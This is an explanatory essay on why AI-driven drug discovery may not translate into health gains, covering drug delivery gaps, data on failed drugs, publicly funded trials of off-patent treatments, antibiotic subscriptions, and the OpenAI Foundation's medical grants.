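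Trefethen also considers the optimists' reply that the huge numbers of AI agents they expect would have enough time to work through such problems, so he should not assume that today's obstacles will last. These agents might well design better factories and robots, though people would still have to build and test them. The optimists could add that so much new labour would make the economy grow much faster, and Trefethen says these treatments need growth. That growth could pay for many scans and nurses in rich countries, but the history of malaria suggests that poor countries might wait much longer.

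### Cures that do not reach patients

Artemisinin has been around since the 1970s and is now very cheap, yet Trefethen says about 600,000 people still die of malaria every year. Steinhardt and colleagues report 610,000 deaths in 2024, about three-quarters of them among children under five. allAfrica's *WHO Warns Africa Off Track On Malaria Goals* (2026) cites the World Health Organization's count of 282 million cases that year, nine million more than in 2023.

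Trefethen points to problems that a better molecule would not solve. A child in rural Tanzania may live too far from a clinic to get artemisinin in time. If the country's drug regulator cannot check imports properly, the medicine may be substandard or fake.

The WHO also cites shrinking aid budgets, climate change and resistance as causes. Of these, new drugs could help most with resistance. Mosquitoes are becoming resistant to insecticides and parasites to drugs, so a cure that works today may stop working. China began the search that led to artemisinin because older malaria drugs were failing. Having cheap drugs now is therefore no reason to stop looking for new ones, even though failures of delivery cause most of the deaths Trefethen describes.

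Hepatitis C is also curable, but the same gap exists in a rich country. Trefethen says that many people in US prisons have the disease and go untreated. The main drugs are small molecules still under patent, and prisons have not budgeted for them. The problem is more the price charged for the drugs than the cost of making them.

Egypt did much better. Trefethen says that health campaigns in the 1970s spread the virus through badly sterilised needles, and that probably more than 10 percent of Egyptians eventually tested positive. The government later screened people, treated those who had the virus and brought the rate close to zero within a few years. Georgia, in the Caucasus, has followed a similar course. Trefethen wants other countries to borrow from an international health funder and do the same. Egypt's campaign shows that a country far poorer than the US can deliver a cure quickly without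 more capable AI, once it decides to.

Burkina Faso may be making similar progress against malaria. It reported just under 2,000 deaths in 2025, down from about 3,500 the year before, according to allAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026). The country director of the charity Malaria Consortium credits everyone involved in malaria control. A single year's fall could also partly reflect the weather or changes in reporting.

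### Who medical research is for

Delivery is harder when researchers developed the drug with other patients in mind. Trefethen says that sub-Saharan Africa has 14 percent of the world's people but 0.7 percent of its researchers. Dattani says that health spending is about $12,000 per person per year in the US and $90 in Nigeria. Companies have little commercial reason to work on diseases whose patients can pay so little. LifeArc says that Africa accounts for only 1 percent of the world market for antibodies.

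Dattani suspects that researchers who develop drugs for richer people think less about whether a product can survive heat or be taken as a pill. Nirsevimab is an example. More than 97 percent of the young children who die of RSV live in low- and middle-income countries, but Love and colleagues explain that its makers designed it for places with a short RSV season. Babies in countries with a longer season might need several doses, and each dose would have to stay cold in transit. As of 2026, no African country had approved it.

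Trefethen says research for rich countries sometimes helps poor ones later. The first mRNA vaccines, made for COVID-19, probably did little for Nigeria at the time. But if researchers keep making the technology more stable and less dependent on refrigeration, it could lead to a vaccine for a different disease there in ten years. His clearest example is lenacapavir, a long-acting injection that prevents HIV infection. The American company Gilead spent years refining the molecule and will earn most of its revenue from the drug in the US, but Trefethen expects women in southern Africa to benefit most.

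Lenacapavir has advantages that nirsevimab lacks. It is a small molecule, so other companies can learn to make it fairly easily, and southern Africa has a great need for it. If AI mostly produces new small molecules, poor countries can expect more benefits of this kind, but they would gain much less from many new cell therapies.

### Trust

People can also refuse a treatment that works and is easy to get. The measles vaccine is excellent, but some parents do not believe that, or distrust the people who tell them so. Trefethen calls public trust "the biggest wild card" in the whole process, because AI might increase it or reduce it.

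He guesses that chatbots have so far improved the medical information people get. Chatbots sometimes make things up, but he thinks they give much better answers than the friends people would otherwise ask. Dattani broadly agrees. A chatbot can summarise the evidence on a vaccine in plain language and answer follow-up questions, which a page of search results cannot do. But she worries about the occasional answer that leads somebody to have a harmful procedure, and about social media filling up with bots and deepfakes, which may be making people trust everything less.

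Trefethen finds it hard to be optimistic about social media now, but he hopes this is a passing phase because everyone has a strong reason to want the truth about their own health. Neither he nor Dattani offers data, though Dattani says she would like to run a trial of how ChatGPT affects trust. Such a trial would need to record whether people went on to get vaccinated, because a parent can accept a chatbot's summary of the evidence on measles and still not take their child to be vaccinated.

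## The reforms and research Trefethen backs

People already know how to fix some of these problems, so Trefethen does not want to wait for better AI. Near the end of the episode he recorded with Dattani in 2025, he accepts for the sake of argument that there will be hundreds of millions of AI scientists, as optimists expect, and predicts that some of the AI scientists' advice will be familiar. For example, they might tell governments to change how health systems pay for antibiotics. He thinks societies would be glad to have spent more on public science in 2025 even if AI improved very quickly.

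His argument is strongest for slow work. If a trial has to follow patients for five years, starting it two years late delays its results by two years, however good AI has become by then. Waiting makes more sense for work that AI may soon do much more cheaply, such as sorting through old medical records.

The founders of the AI company Mechanize argue in *Medical AI isn’t the bottleneck to medical progress* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) that the biggest barrier is a world economy too small to support transformative medicine, which has little to do with medical research. Trefethen agrees that complicated treatments need economic growth. But growth alone would not give any company a reason to test a drug that it cannot sell at a profit.

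Dattani asked Trefethen for three public health problems that more ambition could solve. He proposed using lenacapavir against HIV, copying Egypt's approach to hepatitis C, and using gene drives against malaria. Gene drives spread a chosen gene through wild mosquitoes and might eliminate malaria in some countries, though it could come back. Dattani thinks such campaigns can be cheaper than people assume. She says that eradicating smallpox cost less than the malaria eradication programme received in a year, and that the politics were the hard part.

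### Data on drugs that failed

Regulators usually publish much of their review of a drug they approve, but when a company gives up on a drug, most of the animal tests, trial results and letters to the regulator stay in its files. Trefethen would love to see more of this material published, because it could help other scientists predict which molecules will be toxic. He also expects long-established drug companies to have a big advantage in AI at first, since they can train models on decades of their own failures.

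The FDA already holds much of this material. Trefethen suggests that the agency could put the public interest ahead of keeping companies happy, but he does not know how much more it could release. Companies would object that they paid for the data and that a failed drug can still be valuable. Xanomeline, for example, was shelved for years before other scientists made it part of an approved treatment. If rivals could read the files on every abandoned drug, companies might start fewer risky projects. This objection is weaker for toxicity results than for manufacturing methods. A warning that a molecule damages the liver could protect volunteers in another company's trial without revealing how the molecule is made.

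CTD Commons, a project led by Josh Morrison, the president of the campaign group 1Day Sooner, will find out whether it can get the files for failed or shelved drugs directly from companies and publish them. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, explain that each file, called a Common Technical Document, records a drug's whole history, including its toxicity in animals, how its makers produced it and what the FDA wrote to them. The companies most willing to hand over files may be those with the least to lose, so the collection could be small and unrepresentative. But even a few dozen files might spare another team from repeating a mistake.

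Trefethen also supports collecting new data on unintended drug effects. EvE Bio, a nonprofit, puts tiny amounts of many compounds into laboratory plates and tests how they act on a range of biological targets. It has no drug to sell, so it can publish its results for all drug makers. Its tests can detect when a molecule acts on an unintended target, but they cannot detect harms that take years to appear in patients.

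Another nonprofit project, OpenADMET, studies how the body absorbs and distributes drugs. Mahajan and Trefethen write that drug candidates often fail in trials because nobody can predict these properties well. Better predictions would not save the many drugs that act on the wrong target. OpenADMET will publish measurements and run competitions in which teams predict results they have not seen. A similar contest and a public archive of protein structures helped produce AlphaFold2, the AI system that transformed the prediction of protein shapes.

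### Trials that no company will pay for

A patent gives a company about 20 years to test a drug and sell it at a high price. Once the patent expires, or if the substance is a common supplement, nobody can expect to earn back the cost of a large trial. Trefethen's example is lithium orotate, a supplement that might delay or prevent Alzheimer's. A phase three trial would cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and if it succeeded, anyone could sell lithium.

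The evidence for lithium orotate is still thin. Bruce Yankner, a neurologist at Harvard, says that a low dose restored memory in mice with a version of Alzheimer's, and he hopes the result will carry over to people. Trefethen has little faith in mouse models of the disease. When he announced the OpenAI Foundation's Alzheimer's programme, he called the evidence for lithium and for an off-patent shingles vaccine "suggestive" and said both needed better trials. He firmly supports paying for such trials but does not predict that either treatment will work.

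Nicholas Reville's *Proposing an NIH High-Leverage Trials (HILT) Program* (2026) is the most detailed recent plan for doing this. Reville runs the Center for Addiction Science, Policy, and Research, and wants the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, to run large trials of supplements and off-patent drugs. The programme would publish a list of priorities each year, pay for phase three trials and take successful treatments to the FDA itself. It would also agree with insurers beforehand on the evidence they need to cover a treatment. A US programme already does something similar for children's medicines, but it has only about $25 million a year.

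These trials could be cheaper than usual because people have taken many of the substances for decades. Staff could see patients by video, post the pills to them and get the results from ordinary health records. The wait for long-term safety data, which Trefethen considers the hardest problem, would also be shorter. Some wait would remain because people who choose to take a supplement may differ from trial patients and may take a different dose. Reville cites a 2015 study that attributed about 23,000 emergency visits a year in the US to supplements.

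Existing incentives do little to help. The FDA can give a company three years of exclusive rights to market an old drug for a new use, but doctors can still prescribe another company's generic version. Reville cites an estimate by Budish, Durvasula and colleagues that 200 to 800 new uses for existing drugs are missing because companies stop looking once they lose exclusivity. The estimate comes from a model because nobody can count the missing uses directly.

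Reville's best evidence that public trials can pay for themselves is a study that the National Eye Institute funded in 2008. It found that two drugs for macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, worked equally well, though one cost about $2,000 a dose and the other about $50. Doctors changed what they prescribed, which saved Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, an estimated $40 billion. That would pay for 400 trials at $100 million each. But both drugs were still under patent and doctors were already using them, so this success is weak evidence of how often an untested supplement will work. If a $100 million trial has a 5 percent chance of success, a success has to be worth $2 billion for the programme to break even. Some candidates on Reville's list look unlikely to break even, including ginkgo for preventing dementia, which a large trial has already found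 useless, though he argues that a conclusive negative result would stop people wasting money.

The government could instead promise to pay for results. Market Shaping Accelerator's *Generic drug repurposing AMC* (2025) suggests that Medicare and Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes, could reward companies for finding new uses for generic drugs. The Center for Global Development proposes that those programmes fund uses that save them money, and that the NIH fund uses that improve health without immediate savings. Companies would then bear more of the risk of failure. They would also avoid treatments that seemed unlikely to work, even popular ones. Reville's programme could test those and publish the result.

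### Several treatments in one trial

Dattani wants more drug developers to use platform trials, which test several treatments against one shared control group. Testing five drugs with 300 people in each group takes 3,000 people in separate trials, because each trial needs its own control group, but 1,800 in a platform trial. Volunteers may also find a platform trial more attractive, since five in six of them get a new treatment, compared with half in separate trials.

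Her example is RECOVERY, a British trial that tested about a dozen COVID-19 treatments in two years. Such a trial is harder to organise than an ordinary one because companies work to different schedules, and few want to see their drug do worse than a competitor's in the same study. The design also has a statistical weakness. If patients in the control group happen to do unusually well, every drug in the trial looks worse than it is.

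Trefethen's example is a snakebite trial that his colleague Ray Kennedy funded at Open Philanthropy. It tests two existing drugs that might work against venom. With only two drugs, sharing a control group cuts the number of patients by a quarter. Trefethen thinks both drugs were off patent, which made the trial much easier to set up because a funder did not need a company's agreement. He says most of the drugs in RECOVERY were off patent too. Platform trials therefore suit the kind of treatment Reville wants the NIH to test, and Reville proposes using them to compare several generic antidepressants.

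Fight Aging!'s *The Clinical Trial Abundance Proposals Seem Too Little* reports that some American reformers want to go further and ask what a permanent, national version of RECOVERY could achieve. As its title suggests, it considers their plans too modest. Changing companies' habits may also matter more than changing the rules. Astral Codex Ten's *Links For February 2026* (2026) points to an argument that the FDA already gives good advice on running cheap, simple trials, but drug companies ignore it. A public platform trial could give cautious companies a precedent to copy.

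### Paying for antibiotics by subscription

Antibiotics are the clearest example of how better discovery can fail to produce more drugs. Dattani says AI is getting good at finding new ones, for instance by searching the genomes of bacteria and fungi for compounds that might stop other bacteria from growing. It could also help find pairs of antibiotics where bacteria that resist one become more vulnerable to the other. But doctors save a new antibiotic for the most serious cases, because bacteria become resistant to widely used drugs. A company can therefore make an excellent antibiotic and sell very little of it.

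Under a subscription, the health system pays a fixed amount each year for an antibiotic, however much it uses. The company gets a predictable income, and doctors can keep the drug in reserve. Dattani describes the British version, and Trefethen supports the idea too.

The health service in England began paying subscriptions for two antibiotics in 2022, at up to £10 million a year each. Both drugs already existed, so the contracts cannot show whether subscriptions lead companies to develop new ones. Finding that out will take many years. Ten years at the maximum fee would bring a company £100 million per drug, about as much as one large trial can cost. Subscriptions will probably change what companies develop only if several large countries offer them. Each government would also have to set a price for a drug it hopes to use as little as possible.

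### What Trefethen has funded

At Open Philanthropy, Trefethen's team paid for human trials as well as laboratory research, often for diseases that mainly affect poor countries. Besides the snakebite trial, it paid for developing a cholera conjugate vaccine, which attaches a sugar from the bacterium to a protein so that children's immune systems respond better. The team also shared the cost of a phase two trial.

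The OpenAI Foundation has far more money. Taylor wrote in 2026 that the foundation expected to invest at least $1 billion in the next year across all its programmes, and had committed $25 billion in the longer term to curing diseases and protecting society from AI's risks. Trefethen leads its work on Alzheimer's, public health data and diseases that cause the most death and suffering.

In April 2026 he announced more than $100 million in Alzheimer's grants to six research institutions. He gave no figures for individual grants, but described five kinds of work:

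| What the money pays for | Named collaborators | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping the causes of Alzheimer's in lab-grown brain tissue | Arc Institute | Discovery |
| Designing molecules with AI and testing them in the laboratory | Institute for Protein Design, Mass General Brigham | Discovery |
| Building open datasets on drug activity and the course of the disease | EvE Bio | Data |
| Finding biomarkers in blood and other samples | University of California, San Francisco | Biomarkers |
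| Testing off-patent treatments and analysing patients' data and online reports | None, though Yankner comments on lithium | Trials and data |

Arc Institute researchers will work in cycles, altering the tissue, measuring what happens, using the results to improve an AI model and using the model to help choose the next experiment. In San Francisco, researchers will use AI to analyse blood and other samples, which Local News Matters says should improve diagnosis and make later trials simpler.

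The second programme, Public Data for Health, followed in September with more than $125 million. Besides OpenADMET and CTD Commons, it supports work on personalised cancer vaccines at the University of North Carolina. Doctors design these vaccines by reading a tumour's genes and predicting which targets will appear on its surface. The researchers will measure the targets directly in hundreds of tumours, check how strongly patients' immune systems react and publish the data. The grant is $40 million, almost a third of the programme's announced minimum, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *OpenAI foundation gifts UNC Lineberger a $40M grant for research* (2026).

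Mahajan and Trefethen justify the programme by contrasting medicine with mathematics, where AI can make discoveries that people can check without collecting new data. They expect many of the remaining breakthroughs in medicine to need more observations as well as better models. Dattani had made much the same point on the podcast.

The third programme, on high-burden diseases, was due to begin with a workshop for AI researchers and disease experts. On 1 October 2026, the latest news from Trefethen's team on the OpenAI Foundation's website was still the data programme.

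### How the grants compare with the 2025 argument

The two rounds total more than $225 million, and most of the projects described are about discovery, biomarkers or data. Only the funding for off-patent treatments goes directly to testing whether a treatment helps patients. None of the projects aims to make manufacturing cheaper or to get existing drugs to more people. Trefethen is therefore spending mostly on the part of the process where he already expected AI to help.

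He has good reasons for some of this. A single osteoporosis trial can cost more than twice as much as both rounds combined, while a public dataset costs much less and many teams can use it. Better drugs and biomarkers could also make later trials cheaper, and there is no Alzheimer's cure to manufacture or deliver yet.

Those reasons do not apply to malaria or hepatitis C, where good drugs exist but patients go without them. The cancer grant may add to the manufacturing problem, because each patient needs a different vaccine. The programme on high-burden diseases could make up for this, but Taylor describes it in terms of scientific breakthroughs and cheaper drug development and does not mention delivery.

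The Foundation's link to OpenAI may also influence what it funds. The Foundation is the nonprofit parent that governs the company, according to ABC7 Los Angeles, and Taylor says that OpenAI's financial restructuring in 2025 made the Foundation's large resources possible. It owns a large share of OpenAI, so it has more to spend when the company does well, and a medical success for AI would help the company. This does not make the grants bad, but screening prisoners for hepatitis C would do less to show what AI can do than a new map of Alzheimer's would, even if the screening saved more lives per dollar.

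Gizmodo's *The OpenAI Foundation’s New Alzheimer’s Effort* takes a kinder view, welcoming the Alzheimer's programme as a correction to talk of AI curing everything, because the Foundation put a figure on its spending and said the money would pay human scientists. It notes that four of the five kinds of work involve AI, but says that clinical trials and paying for them are "front and center". That overstates the role of trials, since only one of the five kinds of work pays to run them. But Gizmodo is right to stress the money for human scientists, because the Arc Institute's researchers still have to grow brain tissue and experiment on it before their AI model has anything to learn from.
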